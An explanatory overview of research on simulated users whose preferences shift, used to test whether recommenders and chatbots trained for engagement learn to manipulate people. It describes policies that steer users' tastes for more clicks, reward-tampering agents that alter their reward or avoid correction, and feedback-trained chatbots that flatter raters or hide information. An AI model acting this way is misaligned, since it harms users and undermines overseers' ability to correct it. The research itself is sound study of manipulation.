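# Simulated users with changing preferences as tests for manipulation by AI systems

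## What are simulated users with changing preferences, and why test on them?

A simulated user is a program that stands in for a person using a recommender system or a chatbot. It receives the system's output, such as a list of videos or a reply, and responds as a person might, with a choice, a rating or an answer. Some researchers give these programs tastes or beliefs that shift in response to the system, to find out whether a system trained to please people will learn to change their tastes or beliefs instead.

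Suppose, with invented numbers, that a video service has a single viewer, who likes documentaries and doesn't much like prank clips. She clicks on half the documentaries it offers, because good ones are scarce, and on one prank clip in five. But every prank clip she is shown makes the next one more appealing, raising her chance of clicking by five percentage points, up to a ceiling of 80 per cent. The ceiling is high because the service has an endless supply of prank clips, and someone who likes them is easy to satisfy. Over thirty videos, a service that offers only documentaries gets 15 clicks on average. A service that offers only prank clips is slightly behind after twelve videos, with 5.7 clicks against 6, but draws level at the thirteenth and finishes with about 20.

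The service's policy is the rule it uses to pick the next video from what it has observed. Training adjusts the policy to increase a number called the reward, here one point per click. Rewards based on clicks, watch time, ratings or approval are usually called engagement. A myopic policy maximises only the immediate reward, so it will always offer this viewer documentaries, since a 50 per cent chance of a click is better than 20 per cent. A long-horizon policy maximises the sum of rewards over many steps. It is usually trained by reinforcement learning, a method that tries out actions and makes the well-rewarded ones more frequent. Over twelve videos, the best policy is still to show documentaries. Over thirty, the best policy is to turn the viewer into a fan of prank clips, even if nobody at the service intended it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*,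 Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) make the general point that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, because more content exists for them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than weak ones, so long-horizon training rewards shifting people towards those preferences.

Some companies train their recommender systems for long-run results. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) reports a trial on the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou in late 2024, in which a reinforcement-learning system served a fifth of users and raised average watch time by 0.131 per cent and weekly retention by 0.021 per cent. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a similar effort at Pinterest that uses supervised learning, with signals from later in users' recorded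 histories as a stand-in for long-run reward. A longer horizon is not always more dangerous. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately but reduces trust later, so a myopic policy will recommend it, while a long-horizon policy may learn not to. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) notes that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

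The viewer's taste for prank clips is part of her latent state, which the policy cannot observe and which may also include her satisfaction, mood or beliefs. The policy observes only her behaviour, which can be misleading. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender cannot tell them apart, but if the next article is about federal politics, Alice is more likely to click on it.

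The simulated viewer has two components. The choice model determines how likely she is to choose each video on offer, given her current state (here, a 50 per cent chance of clicking on a documentary). The transition model updates her state after each interaction (here, five points per prank clip), and its rule for updating her tastes is called the preference dynamics. *RecSim* (Mladenov and Hsu, 2019), which announced a Google toolkit for building such simulators, uses the same division. Its choice model can use everything about the simulated user, while the recommender has access only to the observable features. In the prank-clip example, the recommender's incentive to show prank clips comes entirely from the transition model. If the viewer's tastes never changed, documentaries would be the best policy at any horizon.

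The same setup applies to chatbots. The policy picks a reply instead of a video, the reward may be a thumbs-up, and the latent state may include the person's beliefs. In research on chatbots that try to change people's minds, the target, real or simulated, is called the persuadee.

### Why not use logs, or real people?

Every platform already keeps records of what its users did, and these would be the easiest evidence to get, but they only show how users behaved under the policy in use at the time. A service that has always favoured documentaries will have hardly any records of viewers who watched twelve prank clips in a row, and those few viewers are probably unusual. *Simulations in Recommender Systems* (2021), an industry perspective, says that log-based estimates have reasonable statistical power only when the new policy is close to the one that collected the data. Mladenov and Hsu similarly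 complain that MovieLens 1M, a widely used set of film ratings, leaves out many of the factors behind people's choices.

Simulated users also help researchers study cause and effect. In *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users*, Yao, Halpern and colleagues (2020) ask how to tell whether a food recommender causes unhealthy eating or merely reflects what its users like. In observational data, the effects of the recommendations are hard to separate from those of users' unobserved tastes. In a simulator, researchers can keep the user the same and change the recommender.

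A live experiment gets round the limits of logs, since it exposes real people to the new policy, but the tastes themselves stay out of sight. The Kuaishou trial measured watch time, app use and retention. All of these would rise if the app served people better, and all of them would rise if the app made people easier to serve. Carroll and colleagues give this as a reason for simulating in their 2022 experiment: they wanted to check estimates of preferences against the truth, and real interactions never supply the truth. Inside a simulator the researcher can simply read off the latent state at every step. (It is the true state of an invented person, of course.)

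Training a system on real people is ethically worse than only measuring them. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, so a system that learns from real people how to manipulate them does so by manipulating some of them. Setting this up deliberately as a test is hard to defend. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that experiments with actual users would obviously raise ethical questions, and Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, list the absence of ethical risk to participants as one advantage of simulation. Outside researchers could also seldom run the live experiment. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, note that monitoring a deployed recommender requires its owner's permission, which owners rarely give for research that could damage their reputation.

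Some of the reasons are practical. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) stresses that researchers can reuse a simulated user under identical conditions and vary one parameter at a time. In the prank-clip example, they can cut the five-point step to one point, which they couldn't do with a human viewer. Prank clips then get about 10 clicks over thirty videos, compared with 15 for the documentaries, so the incentive disappears.

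### Three uses, and how much realism each needs

The least demanding use of a simulator is to show that an incentive can exist. Winecoff and colleagues give an example from outside the field, the economist Thomas Schelling's simulation of neighbourhood segregation. Almost nothing in it resembles a real city, but it showed that a single preference held by individual residents is enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods.

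Kasirzadeh and Evans's own experiment is of this kind. Their simulated users receive thirty articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources, and articles from the opposing side harden a user's existing leaning. The policy learned to probe each user's leaning first. It then showed left-wing users right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which made them more left-wing, and afterwards collected their clicks on left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not use the strategy on centrists. The result shows that such a strategy can increase clicks and that an ordinary learning algorithm can find it. To show this, the simulated users need to be plausible only in the mechanism under study. Kasirzadeh and Evans say the result tells us less about how the behaviour would look on a real platform.

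Comparing policies before release is more demanding, because the simulated users must respond enough like real ones to rank the policies correctly. *Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems* (2024) describes simulated YouTube Music listeners, trained on logs, that can interact with the production system. The researchers first checked that the simulated listeners reproduced statistics from live data, then tested them on policies that had not been used to generate the data. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) argues that failure in simulation is strong evidence against a system, but success in simulation does not justify claiming success in the real world. The same plausibly holds for manipulation. A policy that steers simulated viewers should be examined more closely before release, but one that does not may still steer real viewers. For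 these comparisons, ranking the policies correctly matters more than estimating their scores accurately. In the 2022 experiment by Carroll and colleagues, several scores estimated with a user model learned from interaction data were far off, but the model still ranked the policies penalised for shifting preferences above the unpenalised ones.

Predicting effects on real people is the most demanding use. Winecoff and colleagues give the example of a working scale model of San Francisco Bay, which the US Army Corps of Engineers built in the 1950s to test a proposed dam. The engineers calibrated its pumps against measurements from the Bay, and the model indicated that the dam would not help the water supply and would do great harm downstream. A forecast of how many viewers a new policy would turn into prank-clip fans, and how fast, also needs calibration, which here means fitting the starting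 tastes, the five-point step and the 80 per cent ceiling to records of real viewers' behaviour. Few simulators are meant to be this accurate. Mladenov and Hsu say that high fidelity in every aspect of user behaviour is not an explicit goal of RecSim, and Carroll and colleagues, whose 2022 simulated users follow a model from economics, say they cannot guarantee the same results with real users.

### Changed tastes, changed beliefs and manipulation

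Suppose the viewer now clicks on prank clips most evenings. The same clicks could come from a change in her preferences, if she has come to enjoy the clips, or from a change in her beliefs, if a run of dull documentaries has convinced her that the service has no good ones left. In the second case, her tastes may not have changed.

Researchers differ on whether and how to separate preferences from beliefs. In *Preference Change*, Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues observe that most models of rational action let preferences change only when beliefs do, and they propose one in which preferences can also change without any identifiable change in belief. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions" and "beliefs" interchangeably. Carroll and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, combine all of these into one "cognitive state", arguing that current methods of learning from human feedback cannot separate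 them, though they concede that it seems strange to treat a mere change of belief as a change in what someone wants. The distinction matters for judging a system because a simulator that tracks beliefs can record that a policy made the viewer believe something untrue, whereas tastes cannot be checked for truth.

Influence is broader than manipulation. On the 2024 paper's definition, a policy influences a person if their preferences evolve differently from how they would have evolved had the system done nothing. Researchers often approximate that baseline, the natural preference shift, with random recommendations. Almost any system that interacts with people will influence them by this standard, and some systems are designed to. In the 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues give the example of software that orders maths exercises so that students learn more. They report that some researchers would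 count all intentional influence as manipulation to be safe, and object that this would count the maths software as manipulative too.

The 2023 paper considers four features that might make influence manipulative: an incentive to influence, intent, covertness and harm. It gives the most weight to covertness. In its account, people who know about the influence are persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't, while people who are manipulated don't know about it. Philosophers have found counterexamples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people commonly call nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure manipulative, even though these are easy to notice. It sorts most accounts into those that define manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure, and none is generally accepted. Intent is also hard to define when the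 manipulator is a trained policy. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could attribute intent based on the aims of the designers, the product or the user, or on effects that someone could have foreseen.

A definition that experimenters can use leaves out covertness and intent. A manipulation incentive exists when a policy gets more reward by changing users in ways they would not endorse than by serving them as they are. The prank-clip service meets the reward condition, because changing the viewer yields 20 clicks and serving her as she is yields 15. It meets the endorsement condition if she would object to being changed. The incentive is a property of the training set-up, and a particular policy may never act on it because it had too little data or training time. To show that a policy does act on it, Kasirzadeh and Evans compare that policy with the one that the same training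 would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

The weak point of the definition is endorsement, because the viewer might object today and be content in a month, and the definition does not settle which of her two opinions counts. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues illustrates this problem with two examples. In one, a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he does not want now but would be glad of afterwards. In the other, an AI trainer can nudge Diana off the couch to exercise, which she does not want while she is tired but is glad of once she has energy. Most people will object to the recommender, and many will approve of the trainer. Yet the two cases are mathematically identical, with the same actions, rewards and transitions between states of mind, so no calculation on the model alone can tell them apart. The experimenter has to decide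 whose endorsement counts before a simulator can detect a manipulation incentive.

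## How is a user whose preferences can be changed described formally?

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the policy, the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward for each step. The next state depends only on the current state and the action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward.

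A model with two user states is enough to show when a policy gets more reward by changing the user. Suppose a user has either taste A or taste B. The policy gets a reward of 1 per step for showing A-content to an A-user, and k per step for showing B-content to a B-user. It gets nothing for showing B-content to an A-user, but each time it does so, the user switches permanently to taste B with probability p. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount g, which is below 1. At g = 0.9, a reward ten steps from now counts about a third as much as the same reward today.

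The policy can serve an A-user with A-content, or push B-content until the user switches. Serving is worth 1 + g + g² + …, which comes to 1/(1 − g). By the same sum, a user who has already switched is worth k/(1 − g). Let V be the value of pushing. The first push earns nothing, and one step later the policy has either a B-user or an A-user to push again:

V = g × [p × k/(1 − g) + (1 − p) × V]

Solving for V gives gpk / [(1 − g)(1 − g + gp)], which exceeds 1/(1 − g) when

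p > (1 − g) / (g(k − 1))

For k = 2 and g = 0.9, the threshold is 0.11. If one push in five succeeds, pushing is worth 12.9 and serving is worth 10. At g = 0.5, pushing is never better than serving, because even a push that always works only ties with it. As g approaches 1, the threshold falls towards zero, so a policy with a high enough g gains by pushing even users who hardly ever switch.

### Adding the user's point of view

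This MDP describes the service's interests completely and the user's hardly at all. It contains what a B-user's clicks are worth, but not what the A-user would think of becoming a B-user. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues add this with the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP), which has five components:

- a set of external states, s;
- a set of cognitive states, θ, covering anything that affects how the person rates events;
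- a set of actions, a;
- a transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next external and cognitive state together, and so contains the preference dynamics;
- a reward function for each cognitive state, which scores every possible step.

The last component is important because each reward function also scores steps that the person would go through in a different cognitive state. For example, suppose a recommender can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. By his original preferences, doing nothing scores 10 and a conspiracy video scores −100, even when he is a believer. By his preferences as a believer, the video scores 100 and doing nothing scores −100. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, which the paper calls normative ambiguity.

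Now suppose the recommender learns from Bob's reactions at the time. The first conspiracy video gives it a reward of −100, and each later one gives +100, as long as it keeps showing them. Over two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps the total is 100, compared with 30, so the recommender gets the most reward by converting Bob to liking conspiracy videos.

The two-taste MDP already has the taste in its state, but Carroll and colleagues argue that an ordinary MDP of this kind either scores each step by the user's current taste, which is only one option among several, or leaves the scoring rule open. They also prove that once a designer has chosen a scoring rule, an ordinary MDP can represent it, if necessary by storing the whole history in the state and giving all the reward at the end. The DR-MDP is therefore useful because it requires the designer to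 choose a scoring rule openly, not because it makes new problems solvable.

### Eight ways to score a changing user

The paper compares eight rules, partly by working out the best policy under each in small examples. The first example is Bob's. The second, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man named Derek who longs to be a poet although it wouldn't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to start, but once he lives as a poet he dislikes it. The third returns to the clickbait problem, with a reader who would otherwise get news. The table lists the best policies when all three people start uninfluenced.

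| Rule | What scores each step | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Preferences at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | Preferences at the end | Converts him | Encourages poetry until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | Preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
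| Natural shifts reward | Preferences the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Preferences at that step, but the policy may not alter their course | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic reward | Preferences at that step, with no regard for later steps | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Clickbait |
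| Privileged reward | One set of preferences that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | All preferences, none of which may rate the policy below inaction | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Recommenders that learn from clicks by reinforcement learning use something close to real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Real-time reward can favour a change that no version of the user supports. In one of the paper's examples, a user scores inaction at 5 and interference at 0, but after interference scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction, but the policy with the highest total score interferes at every step except the last, because the second version scores both actions higher. Adding up the scores assumes that a point from one version of a person is worth the same as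 a point from another, which is contested. The k in the two-taste example depends on the same assumption, since B-users may click twice as often without benefiting twice as much.

Final reward appeals to people who trust hindsight, but it permits even more manipulation. Bob's original objections no longer count at all, so the system gains from changing his preferences even over a single step. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, where raters compare replies after reading them. Raters can end up preferring a reply that flatters them or hides information.

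Under initial reward, the policy gains nothing from a user becoming easier to please, but it can lock in the user's initial preferences. If a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it will go on encouraging them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Initial reward also does not reliably prevent influence. Derek's initial preferences favour a life as a poet, so the policy pushes him into it and keeps him there, although he then rates every step at −10.

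Scoring by the natural preference shift avoids some lock-in because it lets people change their minds as they would have anyway. But Derek, left alone, would keep longing to be a poet, so he gets the same treatment. The rule also leaves no room for helping people develop further than they would have by themselves. Privileged reward could allow for that if the designer knows which preferences are right, but even then, the best life by those preferences can be one that changes them.

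Constrained real-time reward forbids any departure from the natural course of a user's preferences. This protects Bob and Derek, but it also rules out welcome influence. Diana and her AI trainer are mathematically the same case as Bob, so a rule that prevents the AI from influencing Bob also prevents the trainer from getting Diana to be more active.

ParetoUD, which the paper proposes along with the constrained rule, is meant to allow welcome influence. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" (the UD in the name) if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reachable set of preferences. Among such policies, the rule picks one for which no other scores higher under some preferences without scoring lower under others. Inaction is always unambiguously desirable, because it scores the same as itself, and in Bob's and Diana's cases it is the only policy that is.

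The verdict also depends on what counts as inaction. In the two-taste example, suppose each taste's content scores 0 under the other taste. If inaction means showing an empty screen, which also scores 0 under both tastes, then pushing B-content passes the test because it scores no worse than inaction under taste A and highly under taste B. If inaction means continuing to show A-content, pushing B-content fails. ParetoUD, which is too cautious in some settings, can therefore be too permissive in others.

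The examples are small and invented, so they prove that each rule can fail but not how often it would.

### Does a shorter horizon help?

The optimisation horizon is the number of steps over which a policy maximises reward. Some researchers recommend keeping it short to prevent influence, while others have found harmful influence that disappears when it is longer. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these positions by distinguishing three effects of a longer horizon. First, it makes more kinds of influence possible, since a policy trained on five-step episodes can't learn a ten-step plan. Second, it gives influence that initially lowers reward more time to make up the loss, as in the two-taste example. Third, it makes the policy account for later losses of reward, which is why it can discourage clickbait.

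They prove a general result about the second effect for finite DR-MDPs with two cognitive states, no randomness and no way back after the change. If the long-run average reward available after the change is higher than the best average without it, then every optimal policy under real-time reward changes the user once the horizon is long enough. The two-taste example has the same pattern, because whenever k is above 1, a high enough g makes pushing worthwhile.

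Because the effects compete, an incentive can appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one constructed case, inaction earns 1 per step, while influence earns −10 in each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on. The change takes two steps, so a one-step policy cannot bring it about. Influence earns less in total than inaction over horizons of two to five steps, more over six to fifteen, and less again from sixteen on. A test at a single horizon could easily miss such an incentive.

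A policy's real horizon may also be longer than it looks. In 2016, YouTube's system chose each video for its effect on the watch time of the whole session, though each choice was still formally myopic. But the paper argues that if the owner of such a system repeatedly retrains it on the results of its own recommendations, the system should eventually reach the long-horizon policy.

### Tampering and rigging

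Some older models do contain a correct reward function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes an MDP with a modifiable reward function. An implemented reward function determines the agent's reward and can change from step to step, while an intended one represents the real task and never changes. In the paper's example, an agent on a grid is supposed to bring diamonds to a goal area, but its implemented function wrongly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The user corrects the function if the agent passes by, but the agent can also change it by standing on certain tiles. A standard agent sets it to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

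One remedy is to score future steps by the current reward function. An agent that foresees how a correction would change its later behaviour will then avoid the user to protect its current goal. An agent that ignores this effect neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles. The second design is essentially initial reward, except that the agent treats its current reward function as the initial one at every step.

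Unlike the DR-MDP, this model can express the difference between correcting a reward function and tampering with it, because it assumes that the intended function is fixed. If the viewer's taste is treated as the implemented function, someone still has to specify the intended one, which is the point in dispute for Bob and Diana. The safety result for the second design also assumes that the reward function doesn't affect the state of the world, but a viewer's taste does, since it influences what she clicks and whether she comes back.

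The two models also define incentives differently. For Everitt and colleagues, a system has an incentive to influence the user when doing so is a means to more reward. In a DR-MDP, the incentive exists whenever every optimal policy influences the user, even if the change is a side effect that adds no reward.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an agent that must learn its reward function while acting on it. A child asks one parent whether to become a banker, for a reward of 10, or a doctor, for a reward of 1, and accepts the answer as final. Suppose the mother always says banker and the father always says doctor. The child can then choose the answer by choosing whom to ask. This learning process is riggable, meaning that the agent's policy changes which reward function it can expect to end up with. If the parents are certain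 to agree, asking only reveals a fact that was already settled, and the process is uninfluenceable.

Some processes fall in between. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the choice of parent does not change the odds, so the process is unriggable. But the choice can still change the answer, because in some families the parents disagree, and this leaves room for manipulation. Suppose a coin decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, with a reward for winning. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded for losing instead. The odds that it will be rewarded if white wins stay at one half, but the agent can expect more reward after the swap, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

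Riggable learning can make an agent worse off by every standard it might adopt. If asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions, the child still asks her, for a total of 9 instead of 1. Riggable learning can also make an agent avoid asking. In a grid version of the example, Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent in a world where both parents would say doctor. The agent learned to ask neither and went straight for the banker's money. This scored 4.9 under the agent's own estimate, which weighted the two reward functions equally, but −0.1 under the correct reward function. A recommender that gains from not finding out what its users want would have a similar problem, which a DR-MDP with known reward functions cannot represent.

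However, this framework does not represent a person who wants one thing in the morning and another at night. The learning process ends with a conclusion about which reward function was right, and that conclusion is used to score the entire history, much as in final reward. As a remedy, Armstrong and colleagues propose using the reward function that the agent would have learned under a fixed default policy. This resembles scoring by natural preferences, and someone has to choose the default policy.

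### When the policy cannot see the user's taste

The best policies in a DR-MDP may depend directly on the user's cognitive state, which a real recommender cannot observe. A partially observed MDP, or POMDP, hides this state from the policy. The policy instead receives observations, such as clicks, whose probabilities depend on the hidden state. It acts on a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible hidden state and changes with every observation. The grid experiment above is a POMDP with 36 states, one for each combination of twelve locations and three possible beliefs about the right career.

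When a user's tastes are hidden, a policy may misjudge the user or show something only to learn from the response, as the policy in Kasirzadeh and Evans's experiment did. Neither behaviour would make sense if the tastes were visible. A simulated user with a latent state, paired with a policy trained on total clicks, is a POMDP scored by real-time reward. Hiding the state doesn't settle whose preferences should count, so the experimenter still needs one of the eight rules to judge the result.

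It also does not necessarily protect the user. If the user in the two-taste example is known to start with taste A, the policy can push them toward taste B by showing B-content at every step, or serve them by showing A-content at every step. Neither plan uses information about the user's current taste, so the threshold for p is the same as before.

### Extensions from 2026

Newer work models the user in more detail or includes more users. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models a population instead of one person, and examines how the strength of alignment interacts with a changing environment, the structure of social ties and differences between people.

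*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) models a single person but splits the cognitive state into preferences and beliefs about the world, both hidden from the system. Preferences have layers, from passing wants to lasting values. The model also separates the policy's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how an interface frames the options, because designers and institutions control the design. A simulator built this way could attribute a change in taste to the algorithm or to the interface, which the plain DR-MDP does not distinguish.

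They reject ParetoUD as too conservative, since it would probably recommend inaction in most real situations. Their system instead maximises an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to several constraints. It must not create too much conflict between the layers of preference, leave the person with too much regret at the end, or move preferences too far from where a baseline policy would have taken them. The baseline can vary with the setting, so for educational software it might be a human tutor. The system also must not, on average, increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape preferences. When it is unsure what the person wants, it should keep their options open.

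The proposal is a sketch, with the measures, tolerances and baseline still to be chosen, and some of the limits are weaker than they seem. The regret limit uses the person's preferences at the end, so it has the same flaw as final reward, because Bob regrets nothing once he has been converted. Much of the protection therefore depends on the limit on preference change, which compares averages. If taste A counts as 0 and taste B as 1, and a B-video has a one-in-five chance of converting a user with taste A, then showing one B-video moves the average taste by only 0.2. A limit of 0.2 per step would allow this, although one user in five has changed completely.

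## How does a test for manipulation run from start to finish?

The 2022 experiment by Carroll and colleagues contains every step of such a test. They built simulated users whose tastes respond to a recommender, then trained policies on them over a short and a long horizon. They scored the results by the tastes the users started with and by those they would have developed anyway. They then repeated the scoring without looking at the users' true tastes, as a company would have to.

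### Building the user

A user's preferences are a vector, which is a list of numbers with one entry for each feature of the content. Each item is a vector with the same number of entries. A user's engagement with an item is the dot product of the two vectors, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results. In the experiment, both vectors have two entries and a length of 1, so each is a point on a circle, described by a single angle. Engagement is then the cosine of the angle between user and item. A user at 130 degrees has an engagement of 1 with an item at 130 degrees, 0 with an item at 220 degrees and −1 with an item at 310 degrees.

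At each step the recommender shows a slate, which here is a mix of content types and not a list of individual items. The choice model is a logit, a standard formula in economics for choices that are partly random:

P(user picks x) ∝ (share of x in the slate) × exp(β × engagement from x)

The ∝ sign means the probabilities are proportional to the right-hand side and add up to 1. The number β controls how consistently users pick what they like. At β = 0 they pick at random from the slate, and at a high β they nearly always pick something close to their taste. Users have to pick something, which Carroll and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

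In this simulation, β depends on where the user is on the circle. It has two peaks, one of 1 at 80 degrees and one of 4 at 270 degrees. Users at a peak are more predictable than those nearby and engage more with the same slate. If a slate contains every type of content in equal amounts, the formula gives an average engagement of about 0.45 per step at β = 1 and 0.86 at β = 4. A recommender could therefore nearly double its reward by moving users from 80 to 270 degrees, without getting any better at recommending. Users' initial preferences are spread around 130 degrees, between the two peaks, with a standard deviation of 20.

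The transition model is adapted from economics. Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, describe people who adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. Someone who expects to stay in a dull but secure job, for example, might come to care more about security. In the formula of Bernheim and colleagues, a person considering a new worldview looks at the action it would lead to and judges that action twice, by the new worldview with weight 1 − λ and by the current one with weight λ. Carroll and colleagues use the same weighting for tastes:

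value of new preferences = λ × (expected engagement by current preferences) + (1 − λ) × (expected engagement by new preferences)

λ is set to 0.9, so users judge a possible change mostly by the tastes they already have. A second logit model turns the resulting values into probabilities, so users tend to drift towards convenient preferences but don't always.

Whether a taste is convenient depends on what the user expects to be shown, a factor Carroll and colleagues added to the original theory. After each slate, the simulated user cubes the share of each content type and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a slate is 60 per cent comedy and 40 per cent news, the user expects the next one to be 77 per cent comedy. The cubing imitates people's tendency to overestimate whatever comes easily to mind. It also lets the recommender influence the user, because a user who keeps seeing one type of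 content expects more of it, and a taste for it becomes convenient. These expectations and the preference vector make up the latent state.

### Training and scoring the policies

Carroll and colleagues trained the recommenders with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm that improves a policy through small updates. At each step, a policy picks one of six slates, each centred on a different part of the circle. The myopic and long-horizon policies had the same design and training except for the discount, which was 0 for the myopic policy and 0.99 for the long-horizon one. To speed up training, both received the user's choices and running estimates of the user's preferences.

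The long-horizon policy moved users far from their starting points and gathered them near the higher peak at 270 degrees. The myopic policy moved them in the same direction, but not as far. Under a random recommender, most users drifted the other way, towards 80 degrees.

Carroll and colleagues scored each item a user chose by the user's preferences at the time, which measures engagement. To measure unwanted change, they also scored it by the user's initial preferences and by the natural preferences that the same user would have had under a random recommender. Suppose a user's preferences start at 130 degrees and would naturally have drifted to 80, but are now at 270, and the user picks an item there. The item scores 1 by current preferences, −0.77 by initial preferences and −0.98 by natural preferences.

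The table gives total scores, averaged over 1,000 simulated interactions.

| Policy | Engagement | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon policy got 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one. But the items users ended up choosing had slightly negative value by the users' initial preferences, and even lower value by their natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues chose the set-up so that manipulation would increase engagement, so we can't infer from the result how often it would do so elsewhere.

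The penalised policy tests whether the scores can distinguish between policies. It was trained to maximise the sum of all three scores instead of engagement alone, and its users stayed much closer to their initial preferences. This row is evidence that these users' tastes don't change so easily that every policy would score badly.

The row also shows that the myopic policy did harm, since it scored 1.99 by users' initial preferences when 6.21 was possible. It gained nothing from users' later engagement, but its slates still changed their expectations, which in turn changed their tastes. Comparing policies with different horizons measures the extra change from planning ahead but misses any change that both policies cause.

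### What the yardsticks miss

Like the initial-reward rule, scoring by initial preferences penalizes changes that people are glad of, and Carroll and colleagues call it a very crude proposal. Another weakness is that it uses preferences from the start of the measurement, when most people on a platform have already spent years with its earlier recommenders. In an example from their 2024 paper, Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start. The best policy by his initial preferences keeps him one, and draws him back in if he happens to lose interest. Asking him again from time to time would not necessarily help, because he might confirm that he wants more videos.

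The weakness of natural preferences as a baseline is that they have to be estimated with a random recommender. In the 2022 paper, the ideal is the preferences people would develop if they knew all the available content and had full control over their own development, but nobody can collect data on such people. A random recommender has no strategy, but it can still shift preferences. In the simulation it moved most users from around 130 degrees towards 80, because the researchers had put a peak in β at 80 degrees. Measured against this baseline, the drift counts as safe, even though there is no evidence that the users would want it.

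Both yardsticks also depend on which items users choose, so a policy can score badly just by recommending badly. Comparing each score with engagement helps to separate the two problems. A policy that recommends badly but leaves tastes alone will have low scores on all three measures, while one that changes tastes will have high engagement and low scores on the other two. Carroll and colleagues use the gap between engagement and each of the other scores to measure how far preferences have shifted. For initial preferences, the figures in the table give a gap of 7.57 for the long-horizon policy and 3.72 for the myopic one. The gap for the penalised policy is −0.93, because its users chose items that suited their initial preferences better than their current ones. A real distance can't be negative, so the gap is only a rough measure. The paper treats a large gap as a reason to investigate a policy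 further, not as proof of manipulation.

### Repeating the test without the true preferences

Because a company can't look up its users' preferences, Carroll and colleagues repeated the scoring with a user model that had learned only from slates and choices. They generated 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, using 7,500 for training and 2,500 for validation. In half of the trajectories, the recommender concentrated on a randomly chosen type of content at each step. In the other half, it showed an even mix 80 per cent of the time.

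The model is a small transformer, the type of neural network that chatbots use. It takes a user's history and estimates how likely each possible preference is at the next step. The data contains users' choices but not their true preferences, so the choice model converts this estimate into a prediction of the user's next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the actual choices. This works only if the researchers know the choice model, and they assumed they did.

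The researchers forecast the effects of a new policy by running it against the learned model. The policy offers a slate, the model predicts the user's preferences and samples a choice from them, and that choice is added to the history before the next round. Estimating natural preferences, which are those the user would have had under random slates, takes an extra step because the user never saw those slates. The model first infers the user's initial preferences from the recorded choices, then predicts how they would have changed.

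On validation data, the model predicted preferences almost as well as exact inference with full knowledge of the users' equations. It also reproduced how the preferences of 1,000 users drifted under a random recommender. It still estimated preferences well when given a somewhat wrong choice model. Larger errors in the choice model made these estimates worse, but they also made the model's predictions of choices worse, which a company could notice. The model was least accurate at estimating what users' preferences would have been under a different policy, which is the estimate the natural-preference yardstick requires.

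The next table compares the model's estimates with the truth for two long-horizon policies, both trained on the true simulated users.

| Score | Unpenalised, true | Unpenalised, estimated | Penalised, true | Penalised, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 7.49 | 5.58 | 5.28 | 5.42 |
| By initial preferences | −0.08 | 1.28 | 6.21 | 5.57 |
| By natural preferences | −1.09 | 2.05 | 4.57 | 3.88 |
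| Sum | 6.33 | 8.91 | 16.05 | 14.87 |

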